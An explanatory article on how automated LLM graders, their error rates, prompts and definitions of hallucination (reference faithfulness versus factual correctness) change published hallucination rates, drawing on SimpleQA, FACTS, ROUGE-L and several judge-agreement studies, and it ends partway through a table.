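# How automated graders change measured hallucination rates in language models

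## How does an automated grader turn answers into a hallucination rate?

A large language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a question or instruction. It sometimes writes things that are false or that the document it is summarising does not support, and researchers call these hallucinations. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers, or of a stated subset of them, that an evaluation marks as containing a hallucination.

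In most published evaluations, a second language model reads each of the tested model's answers and returns a verdict. Researchers call this second model an LLM judge, an autorater or a grader. The grader works from written instructions and makes mistakes of its own, so a published hallucination rate depends on the grader and its instructions as well as on the tested model.

### One question, from answer to rate

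SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, is a simple example of the process. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) illustrates it with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup.

People decide on the answer before any tested model sees the question. For SimpleQA, one annotator wrote each question with an answer and a link to a web page supporting it. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. The answer they agreed on is the reference answer, in this case "Wout Weghorst".

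Suppose the tested model answers the question by saying that Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11'. A script inserts the question, the reference answer and this reply into the grading prompt, a fixed text of instructions and worked examples. SimpleQA's worked examples use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. An answer that names Malia and Sasha in either order is correct, but one that adds "Susan" is incorrect. Other rules cover typos, numbers and details that the question already implies. The prompt ends with an instruction to return a single letter, and the grader, a version of ChatGPT, returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. The Weghorst reply gets an A, whereas "Virgil van Dijk" would get a B. The grader has no search engine here and relies on the reference answer and what it retains from training, so a faulty reference can lead it to mark a correct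 answer B.

The rest of the evaluation is counting letters. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and did not attempt the other 1.0%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 60.8% of all questions, or about 61.4% of the questions it attempted. The choice of denominator makes little difference for a model that nearly always answers, but a large one for Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. Haiku got 19.6% of all questions wrong, but 79% of those it attempted. The same grades therefore give Haiku a hallucination rate about a third of GPT-4o's by the first measure and clearly higher than GPT-4o's by the second.

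### Why graders replaced people and string matching

The older method was to check whether the model's answer matched the reference answer character for character, after standardizing capitals and punctuation. This worked tolerably when question-answering systems copied short phrases out of documents, but it marks correct answers wrong when models write whole sentences. The Weghorst reply above, for example, is correct but would fail because it is a sentence and the reference is a name.

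In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared exact matching with human judgement on 301 questions from an established benchmark. They judged every distinct answer from 12 systems by hand. Without example questions, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact matching and 71.4% by human judgement. One question asked for a former name of Beijing, and the benchmark listed "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct. Human judgement also changed the ranking of systems. When given example questions, InstructGPT scored 33.9% by exact matching, far behind the leader's 53.2%, but ranked first by human judgement.

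Exact matching still marks correct answers from newer models as wrong when they are worded differently from the reference. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) looks separately at the items on which none of the tested models reproduced the reference wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.2% of these items correctly, but exact matching would have given it a score of zero on them.

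A looser rule that passes any answer containing the reference makes the opposite mistake of passing some wrong answers. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) gives the example of a question about moving quickly on foot. The reference is "run", so the wrong answer "a bank run" would pass.

Human marking avoids both mistakes but costs too much to repeat. Kamalloo and colleagues needed two annotators for 1,490 question-answer pairs, and a third for the 202 on which the first two disagreed. The SimpleQA paper tested eight models on 4,326 questions, which makes about 34,600 answers, and each new model adds another 4,326. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model judges as a low-cost and scalable alternative to people.

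An automated grader has to be accurate as well as cheap. When Kamalloo and colleagues tried InstructGPT as a grader, it accepted 30 of 47 answers that humans had rejected as unsupported, and they concluded that no automated method could yet replace human evaluation. GPT-4 accepted 9 of the same 47. Two years later, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reported that recent models excel at matching a free-form response to a reference answer but do much worse as judges without one.

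### What the grader compares the answer with

SimpleQA's arrangement, comparison with a short reference answer, suits questions that have one brief answer. It gives one grade per question.

In other evaluations, the grader checks the response against a document instead of a reference answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding v2, in which the tested model receives a text of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and a request, such as explaining how window-washing robots work, that it must answer using only that text. The grader decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and one unsupported claim fails the whole response. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each grade every response, and the benchmark averages their results. A further check fails responses that are too vague to meet the request, so subtracting a model's score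 from 100% gives a figure that includes evasive responses as well as hallucinations.

A program can also split a long answer into individual claims, find evidence for each one and ask the grader about them separately. *FactBench* (2024) uses a prompt of this kind, in which the grader sees one statement with several pieces of retrieved knowledge and labels it supported, unsupported or undecidable. The rate is then calculated over claims instead of whole responses. If a biography contains twenty claims and one is false, its hallucination rate is 5% when counted by claim, but the whole biography fails under the FACTS Grounding rule. Whoever calculates the rate must also decide whether an undecidable claim counts as a hallucination, as a success or not at all.

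### Measuring the grader's own errors

To find out how often a grader errs, researchers ask people to label some of the same answers and treat the human labels as correct. Each of these answers falls into one of four cells. The counts below come from *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), which checked an automatic detector of overt numerical hallucinations against labels on which the human annotators agreed.

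| | Humans: hallucinated | Humans: not hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 87 | 7 | 94 |
| Detector passes | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| Total | 88 | 54 | 142 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound answers that the grader flags: 7 of 54, or 13.0%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of hallucinated answers that it passes: 1 of 88, or 1.1%. The denominators are the human totals in the columns. The FPR differs from the share of the grader's flags that are mistaken, which is 7 of 94. Papers also differ in which outcome they call "positive". Wei and colleagues are looking for correct answers, so they call a correct answer that the grader rejected a false negative. Here the positive outcome is a hallucination, so the same mistake is a false positive.

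Neither rate is fixed for a given program. The detector's false negative rate rose from 1.1% to 46.6% on a harder category of error, which required it to verify the absolute size of a figure.

Cohen's kappa condenses the four cells into one number, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance if each labeller kept their own overall rate of flagging. In the table, the detector and the humans agree on 134 of 142 cases, or 94.4%. The detector flags 66.2% of cases and the humans 62.0%, so they would agree on about 54% by chance alone. That gives a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

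The correction for chance matters most when hallucinations are the minority. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate graders on 320 responses with human ratings, and their published precision and recall are enough to recover the counts. Humans found 68 of the 320 responses ungrounded, or 21%, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them 79% of the time and have a kappa of zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the benchmark's original prompt, came close to passing everything. It agreed with the humans on 80.9% of responses but flagged only 13 and missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded ones. GPT-5 with a revised prompt agreed less often, on 71.6%, but missed only 22. The kappas, 0.19 for Gemini and 0.32 for GPT-5, give a more sensible ranking. But Gemini would have reported a hallucination rate of 4% and GPT-5 a rate of 36%, and the kappas alone don't show that one rate is too low and the other too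 high.

Some papers compute kappa between two automated graders, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) does for its verifier and a second judge. A high kappa between automated graders is weaker evidence that the grades are correct, since both graders may make the same mistake.

### From grader errors to the measured rate

The two error rates determine what the grader will report, on average, for any true rate. The derivation needs only a division of the answers into two groups. A share of them equal to the true rate really is hallucinated, and the grader flags all of these except the fraction it misses, so it flags (1 − FNR) of them. The remaining share, (1 − true rate), is sound, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction FPR. Every flagged answer belongs to one group or the other, so the two contributions add up:

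measured rate = true rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true rate) × FPR

Lee and colleagues use the law of total probability to derive the same identity for the share of correct answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this identity the classical misclassification relationship.

If a model hallucinates in 10% of its answers, a grader with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 8% will report a hallucination rate of 16.2%. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are hallucinated, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 72 of the 900 sound answers, which brings the total to 162. The measured rate is 62% higher than the true rate, even though the grader judges 918 of the 1,000 answers correctly. This happens because there are nine times as many sound answers as hallucinated ones, so even a small FPR produces many false flags.

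With this grader, even a model that never hallucinated would score 8%. The overstatement shrinks as the true rate rises and disappears at a true rate of FPR / (FPR + FNR), here 44%, where the misses and false alarms cancel. Above that point, the grader understates the rate. The grader also shrinks differences between models. A second model with a true rate of 20% would measure 24.4%, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2. This assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons can be systematically wrong when it does not. It also notes that evaluators routinely publish raw judge scores as though they were estimates of quality, with no correction or confidence interval. If the FPR and FNR have been measured, the identity can be solved to estimate the true rate.

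SimpleQA's own quality check shows the effect on real data. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect, a measured rate of 5.6%. When the team read all 56, they found that 15 were correct answers the grader had rejected, which made up more than a quarter of the measured rate. If the grader made no mistakes among the 944 answers it passed, as the team assumed, its FPR was about 1.6%. Another 28 or so exposed faults in the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions or sources that contradict each other. Only 13 were the person's own mistakes. The identity accounts for the grader's errors but not for the benchmark's faults, because a grader that faithfully applies a bad reference answer is working as intended.

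### What can change while the answers stay the same

If a model's saved answers are graded twice, any difference between the two hallucination rates comes from the grading. That difference can arise in four main places.

The criterion defines what the grader must count as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reference faithfulness, which requires the reference to support everything in the answer, from factual correctness, which requires the answer to contain no false specific claim. In the Weghorst example, the reference contains only his name, so the two goal times in the reply count as hallucinations under the first criterion, but under the second only if they are false. A grader that splits answers into claims still needs to be told which criterion to apply.

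Researchers can change the grader model while keeping its instructions the same. For example, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a SimpleQA grading prompt with GPT-5-mini instead of OpenAI's original ChatGPT grader.

Graders need a rule for uncertain answers, and these rules differ between papers. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has the grader count even a random guess as an attempt and ignore the wording around it, while the prompt in *Cortex* (2026) has the grader mark answers that are too vague as not attempted.

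Finally, a grader can be given evidence beyond the reference answer. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) adds a context passage so that the grader can accept a valid answer that the reference omits.

Changing the questions or the tested model's instructions alters the answers themselves. The paper just mentioned also tells the tested model to keep its answers very short, which leaves less room for a false detail. Giving the tested model a search engine has a much larger effect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect scores on its revised version of SimpleQA when models can use tools.

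Published revisions often change both the grading and the questions, and Haas and colleagues are unusual in listing the steps separately. Their summary score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. At one stage they kept the same 1,073 questions and only added acceptable ranges to the numerical reference answers. A reply that put Edinburgh Castle's 2018 visitors at 2,111,532, when the reference was 2,111,578, went from incorrect to correct, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. They then dropped 73 questions that leading models all got right, and the score fell to 55.6%. Comparing only the first and last scores would show a drop of 0.9 points and hide the two separate changes.

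## How does the definition given to the grader change the rate?

A tested model often answers a question correctly and then adds something the reference answer does not mention. If the addition is true, the answer counts as a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues had seven graders apply both criteria to the same 900 answers, and for two of the graders, the choice of criterion changed a tested model's hallucination rate by more than 40 points.

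### What each criterion counts

The study defines each criterion as a function that returns 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. In the formulas below, a is the answer, R is the set of reference answers and c is a single claim in a. R ⊨ c means R gives sufficient evidence for c, R ⊭ c means it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means it contradicts c.

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c

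y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is verifiable and not true

A claim is verifiable if it asserts something specific, such as a name, a date or a number.

One of the study's questions asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". Four possible answers illustrate the cases that Valjakka and colleagues distinguish:

| Answer | Type | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
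|---|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | Correct, nothing added | 0 | 0 |
| "Brisbane" | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" | Correct, with a false detail | 1 | 1 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" | Correct, with a true detail | 1 | 0 |

The criteria disagree only in the last row. A true, consistent reference cannot support a claim that is false or that contradicts it, so every answer that counts as a hallucination under factual correctness also counts as one under faithfulness. A perfect faithfulness grader therefore cannot report a lower rate than a perfect factual correctness grader. The gap between the rates is the share of answers that go beyond the reference without containing anything false. These answers may add true details or remarks too vague to check, since the second formula counts neither as a hallucination.

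Faithfulness is often the right criterion when a model summarises a document, because a summary shouldn't add statements that aren't in the document, even true ones. It is less suitable when the reference is a single word written to identify the right answer.

*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses another definition. Its annotators label an otherwise sound answer with some inaccurate information as no hallucination, and record the inaccurate words separately. They would presumably pass "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland", which fails under both formulas. Their guidelines also use "faithfulness hallucination" to mean an answer that misinterprets the question, rather than one that a reference answer doesn't support.

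### The same answers under different prompts

Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They had three small models with downloadable weights answer each question, Meta's Llama-3-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference answer and consulting Wikipedia or the web when it did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271 (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

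The graders worked from three prompts. Prompt p1, which is short, defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and it forbids outside knowledge. Prompt p2 uses factual correctness as its criterion. It distinguishes "absent from reference" from "contradicted by reference", then sets out a decision tree of five questions, such as whether the answer matches the reference and whether it adds a false detail. Prompt p3 keeps p2's criterion and adds a branch for questions whose reference is itself a non-answer, such as "unknown".

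The study reports the difference between each grader's hallucination rate and the annotator's. Adding these differences to the annotator's rates gives the figures that a benchmark would have published. Each cell shows the rate under p1, then under p2:

| Grader | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% → 47.0% | 79.3% → 37.7% | 99.0% → 58.7% |
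| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% → 42.7% | 57.3% → 34.7% | 89.3% → 53.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 59.7% → 43.0% | 46.0% → 36.0% | 68.7% → 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3% → 44.3% | 44.7% → 35.7% | 54.3% → 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% → 47.0% | 66.3% → 32.7% | 71.3% → 45.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.3% → 40.0% | 56.3% → 29.7% | 60.0% → 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% → 20.7% | 59.0% → 22.3% | 58.3% → 12.7% |

Under p1, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers (99%). It caught all 153 that the annotator considered hallucinated, but it also flagged 144 of the other 147, a false positive rate of 98%. A measured hallucination rate this close to 100% gives almost no information about the tested model. p1 also hid most of the difference between the other two models. Llama-3-8B's hallucination rate was 6.7 points higher than Gemma-2-9B's according to the annotator, but only 1.7 points higher according to GPT-5.4.

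With the same p1 prompt and the same Mistral-7B answers, Claude Opus 4.7 reported a rate of 54.3%, about 45 points lower than GPT-5.4. Switching to p2 lowered Claude's rate by only two points. The human labels can't show whether Claude was the better grader under p1, because the annotator judged factual correctness and p1's criterion is faithfulness. Under a literal reading of p1, almost any full-sentence answer to a question with a one-word reference counts as hallucinated, and GPT-5.4 appears to have graded that way. Claude seems to have applied a criterion closer to factual correctness, but it also passed 18 answers that the annotator had marked as hallucinated, which should fail under either criterion. Valjakka and colleagues attribute the contrast to the two graders' default interpretations of an ambiguous criterion, and leave the cause open.

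The success of p2 presents a similar difficulty, because p2 spells out much the same rules as the annotator followed. With GPT-5-mini, the study's main grader, kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.76 on Llama-3-8B's answers, from 0.50 to 0.77 on Gemma-2-9B's and from 0.19 to 0.63 on Mistral-7B's. One would expect some improvement when the grader and annotator start using the same definition. If the annotator had labelled for faithfulness, p1 might well have done better, a comparison the study leaves to future work. The results therefore show how much a published rate can change when the prompt and the intended criterion differ, but they don't establish that factual correctness is the better criterion.

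The gain from p2 with GPT-5-mini appeared in all three datasets. It was smallest on HotpotQA for two of the three tested models, probably because the annotator found hallucinations in 72.3% of the HotpotQA answers, which left fewer hallucination-free answers for the grader to flag wrongly under p1.

The rates GPT-5-mini measured under prompt p3 were within three percentage points of those it measured under p2. Some other graders' measurements changed more. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, measured Gemma-2-9B's hallucination rate at 32.7% under p2 and 46.3% under p3, compared with the annotator's 38.0%. Its kappa changed little, though, from 0.61 to 0.56.

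GPT-5-nano mislabeled 16% of Llama-3-8B's answers under p3, but its 24 false positives and 24 false negatives cancelled out, so the hallucination rate it measured matched the annotator's 44.7%.

### When the right definition makes a grader too lenient

Llama-3-8B erred in the opposite direction. Under p2, it missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinated answers. It flagged only 38 of the model's 300 answers, two of them wrongly. The annotator found Mistral-7B the least accurate of the three tested models, but Llama-3-8B's grades make it the most accurate, with a hallucination rate of 12.7% against 20.7% and 22.3% for the other two.

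A mismatch of criteria can't explain this, since p2 and the annotator used the same one. Llama-3-8B was also able to apply the rule, at least in simple cases. Valjakka and colleagues first gave all seven graders six such cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, and every grader passed all six. They conclude that small models follow the rule less reliably on realistic answers.

Gaps in the graders' knowledge may also contribute, although the study did not test this. Under p1, a grader only has to compare the answer with the reference. Under p2, it has to judge whether an added date or name is false. A one-word reference doesn't contain that information, so the judgment depends on what the grader learned in training. The other two small graders also passed many of Mistral-7B's hallucinated answers under p2: Gemma-2-9B missed 61 and Qwen2.5-7B missed 52, compared with 17 to 37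 for the four graders from OpenAI and Anthropic. If this explanation is right, factual correctness is harder to automate than faithfulness, and a cheap grader may apply faithfulness more consistently even where it is the wrong criterion.

### Separating the definition from the length of the prompt

Prompt p2 is much longer than p1 and has a decision tree, so the extra guidance could have produced the improvement without any help from the new definition. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote two more prompts. One puts p1's faithfulness criterion into p2's structured format. The other reduces p2 to a short definition, which includes the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." GPT-5-mini then graded all 900 answers under all four prompts in a single run. The annotator's rate across the three tested models was 44.6%, and GPT-5-mini's rates, worked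 out from its errors, were:

| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Factual correctness | 43.8% | 44.1% |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness lowered the rate by 29 points with the short prompts and by 34 with the structured ones. Agreement with the annotator (kappa) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 with the short prompts and from 0.31 to 0.74 with the structured ones. Structure mattered much less. Adding structure to the factual-correctness prompt changed the label on 4.3% of answers and raised kappa by 0.025, too little to distinguish from no effect. It lowered agreement when added to the faithfulness prompt, because GPT-5-mini then flagged even more sound answers. A longer prompt does not make up for the wrong definition and can lead the grader to apply that definition more thoroughly.

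The comparison changes both the definition and whether the grader may use outside knowledge, which both faithfulness prompts forbid and both factual-correctness prompts permit. The fall in the rate therefore reflects the grader's use of its own memory as well as the new wording. This is hard to avoid, since a grader needs some knowledge of the world to judge a detail the source doesn't mention.

### Removing the added details

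If p1 produces false positives because sound answers contain extra details, deleting those details should remove many of the false positives. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on the 140 answers that both annotators had considered free of hallucination. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reduced each answer to its core only by deleting words. People then compared each shortened answer with the original, without seeing the grades, and rejected two of the shortened answers. In the remaining 138 pairs, the average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

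GPT-5-mini graded both versions under p1. Its false positive rate was 52.9% on the full answers (73 of 138) and 23.2% on the shortened ones (32 of 138). Deleting the extra material turned 45 false positives into correct passes and produced four new false positives. For example, GPT-5-mini flagged the original answer to the River Yarra question, which added that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, but passed the shortened version.

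This is good evidence that added material causes a large part of the excess under p1. The remaining 23.2% is harder to interpret. Some of it may be ordinary grader error, but some of the 32 shortened answers may also still have contained unsupported details, because the people who checked them confirmed only that the core was intact and were instructed not to assess whether any elaboration remained.

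### How far the figures generalise

The size of these effects depends on the kind of answers and references in the study. All the questions were in English and had short references, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model might add more or less detail to its answers, and a longer reference would support more of that detail. A single annotator supplied the labels behind every rate in the first table, and Valjakka and colleagues did not record how many of those labels required research beyond the reference.

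A limit on answer length also cut off 258 of the 900 answers, 192 of them on TruthfulQA. Graders agreed with the annotator less often on these. With GPT-5-mini under p2, kappa was 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on cut-off ones. Length in general seems to be the cause, because agreement also fell as complete answers grew longer. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, p2 improved agreement on both complete and cut-off answers, so truncation did not cause the improvement.

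### Definitions inside word-overlap scores

An automatic measure with no written instructions still applies a definition of hallucination. ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer and by the number in the reference, then combines the two fractions into one score between 0 and 1. Many studies of hallucination detectors count an answer as hallucinated if its score falls below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

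Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model replies with a correct 12-word sentence that names the author and ends with the year. The shared sequence is one word long, so the two fractions are 1/12 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 2/13, or 0.15. An answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), which falls below 0.3 once the answer has six words. A threshold of 0.3 therefore makes every answer of six or more words count as a hallucination when the reference is one word.

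The score is too high for some short wrong answers. When a model was asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, it answered "23 episodes", but the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the answer scores 0.5 and passes the 0.3 threshold.

Janiak and colleagues graded the same answers with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o-mini. For Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google search questions, ROUGE-L gave an accuracy of 7.8% and GPT-4o-mini gave 39.0%. The study counted every answer that wasn't correct as a hallucination, so the hallucination rates were 92.2% and 61.0%. When the tested model first saw five example questions with brief answers, the rates were closer, at 79.1% and 64.2%. This fits the formula, since the examples encourage short answers. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B on questions from SQuAD, again with examples, ROUGE-L gave the lower hallucination rate, 78.0%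 compared with 81.7% from GPT-4o-mini.

They also asked three people to label 200 of Mistral-7B's answers, deliberately chosen from cases where ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. People judged 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged to be hallucinated (a precision of 0.40), compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Because of how the answers were chosen, these figures show which method people tended to side with and don't estimate either method's error rate on ordinary answers.

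Such labels also distort research on hallucination detectors, which are programs that predict from a model's behaviour whether an answer is false. Researchers often score a detector by the probability that it ranks a hallucinated answer above a correct one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Janiak and colleagues tested answer length alone as a detector for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open. It scored 0.93 against ROUGE-L's labels and 0.63 against GPT-4o-mini's. Most of its apparent performance against ROUGE-L arose because ROUGE-L's labels themselves depend on length.

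Valjakka and colleagues found that ROUGE-L mostly errs in the other direction, missing hallucinations, because they used lower thresholds. They chose the thresholds that agreed best with their annotator, which were between 0.03 and 0.07. At 0.03, ROUGE-L marks a correct answer with a one-word reference as a hallucination only if the answer has at least 66 words, but it can pass a wrong answer that shares a few words with a longer reference. When they chose the thresholds on part of the data and applied them to the rest, ROUGE-L gave hallucination rates of 28% to 31% for the three tested models, while the annotator had found 38% to 51%. Lowering the threshold reduced false alarms but missed more hallucinations, and kappa stayed below 0.5. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, did no better overall.

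### Entailment models as faithfulness graders

An entailment model is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Used as a grader, it checks whether the answer follows from the reference, so it measures reference faithfulness alone. When the reference is only a word or two, almost no answer passes, because "Melbourne" on its own doesn't imply any full sentence about the River Yarra.

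Valjakka and colleagues tested an entailment model with 11 billion parameters and flagged any answer with an entailment probability below 0.5. Its error counts imply hallucination rates of 96.0% for Llama-3-8B, 95.3% for Gemma-2-9B and 96.3% for Mistral-7B. At least 98% of the entailment model's errors on each model's answers were false positives. Even at a threshold of 0.01, which gave the best agreement with the annotator, kappa did not exceed 0.40. No threshold lets a model of this kind separate true additions from false ones, because both are equally absent from the reference.

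### Telling the grader to be strict

Grading prompts sometimes tell the grader to be strict without changing the stated criterion. The evidence on this wording comes from exam marking, where graders award points instead of labelling hallucinations. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models mark 570 students' programming exams, which two people had also marked independently. The two human marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35.

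The neutral prompt describes the grader as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The harsh version calls it "a HARSH teaching assistant", tells it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and adds "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Under the harsh version, 14 of 17 models with downloadable weights were at least 8 points away from the human average, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became harsher without giving nearly every student zero. For instance, GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 points to 4.43.

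The error came from the rules about withholding credit and had little to do with the harsh tone. When Habibullah and colleagues replaced "HARSH" with "FAIR" and kept the other two sentences, Mistral-Small-24B was still off by about 25 points. When they kept only the harsh opening, each of the three models they tested stayed within two points of its neutral result. Similarly, in the GPT-5-mini comparison, the definition of a hallucination mattered more than the format of the prompt.

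On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same harsh wording made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Under the neutral prompt, most of the models had given too many marks on that exam, and the harsh wording offset part of the excess. Strict wording could similarly make a hallucination grader look more accurate if the grader had been too lenient on the answers used to test it, although this study did not test graders on hallucinations.

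## How much does the rate change when only the grader model changes?

Two strong graders can mark the same answers almost identically. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the same prompt and the same 4,160 responses, and the two graders chose the same label for 98.2% of them. In an older study of trivia answers, changing the grader moved the rate by several percentage points, and by much more when one grader was a small model.

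The direction of the disagreements matters as well as their number. Suppose two graders mark the same N answers. Grader A flags a answers that B passes, and B flags b answers that A passes. Then:

difference between the two rates = (a − b) / N

share of answers they disagree on = (a + b) / N

When two graders score the same answers, their hallucination rates can differ by at most the share of answers they disagree on. If they disagree on 10% of answers, the rates could be anywhere from equal, when the disagreements split evenly, to 10 points apart, when the same grader marks every disputed answer as a hallucination.

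### Two strong graders on short answers

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 language models to see which facts from Wikipedia they could recall. Their two graders disagreed on about 75 of the 4,160 responses, so switching graders can change the share marked incorrect by at most 1.8 percentage points over the whole sample. The rates for individual models could change more if the disagreements cluster in a few models, because each model has only about 320 responses on average.

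Agreement was likely on this task because the tested models were told to reply with only the answer, and the team discarded questions that had more than one possible answer. If the reference answer is "Oasis" and the reply is the name of a band, the grader only has to decide whether the two names refer to the same band. That takes little knowledge of music, and there are no added details to check. SimpleQA has a similar design. Wei and colleagues wanted questions with a single, indisputable answer because these are easy to grade, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes grading as efficient with either OpenAI's models or another company's.

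The graders could assign one of four labels: correct, incorrect, partially correct (right, but at a different level of detail) and other (no attempt, or impossible to verify). In most disagreements, Gemini chose "partially correct" or "other" and GPT-5 chose "correct" or "incorrect". Calderon and colleagues read these cases and usually agreed with Gemini's labels. They don't find this surprising, because they had refined the prompt by studying Gemini's mistakes. GPT-5 might have done better with a prompt refined by studying its own mistakes.

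The study calculates accuracy only from responses labeled correct or incorrect, and drops those labeled "partially" or "other". Calderon and colleagues conclude that their results don't depend on the choice of grader, because most disagreements between graders involve the dropped labels. But this reasoning works only if both calculations leave out the same responses, and each grader drops only the ones it labels "partially" or "other" itself. For example, if Gemini marks 600 of 1,000 responses correct, 350 incorrect and 50 partial or other, the error rate is 350/950, or 36.8%. If GPT-5 marks 18 of those 50 incorrect and agrees on everything else, its error rate is 368/968, or 38.0%.

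This effect is small, and fewer than 5% of responses got either label. The labels matter more for weak models, though. When Calderon and colleagues counted partial answers as successes, the share of facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context barely changed, from 95.3% to 95.7%. For Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, it rose from 42.9% to 48.3%. Graders with different standards for "partially" would therefore disagree more about Gemma3-4B than about GPT-5.

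### Similar agreement with people, different rates

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, also chose a task on which people agree. They had nine models give short answers to 400 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Eleven language models then graded every answer against the reference answers, replying only "correct" or "incorrect". Two string-matching rules graded the same answers for comparison.

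Three people marked a separate set of 1,200 answers and matched their majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Because they agreed so closely, the team used one human marker per answer for the main comparison. The team used Scott's pi (π) to measure agreement between the grader and the human. Scott's pi resembles Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the two markers' pooled rates. Cohen's kappa uses each marker's own rate, so it penalizes a grader less for being more lenient than the human.

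The three best graders had a π of 0.87 or 0.88, while the people scored 0.96 against their majority. The table shows the share of each tested model's answers that the human and six of the graders marked incorrect. These shares include refusals because the graders had only two labels.

| Grader | π | Llama-2-7B base | Llama-2-13B chat | Mistral-7B chat | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 37.50% | 43.50% | 39.25% | 8.50% |
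| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 39.50% | 41.00% | 43.50% | 10.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 38.00% | 35.25% | 39.50% | 7.75% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.88 | 35.75% | 36.00% | 37.50% | 7.25% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 27.50% | 25.25% | 28.00% | 3.75% |
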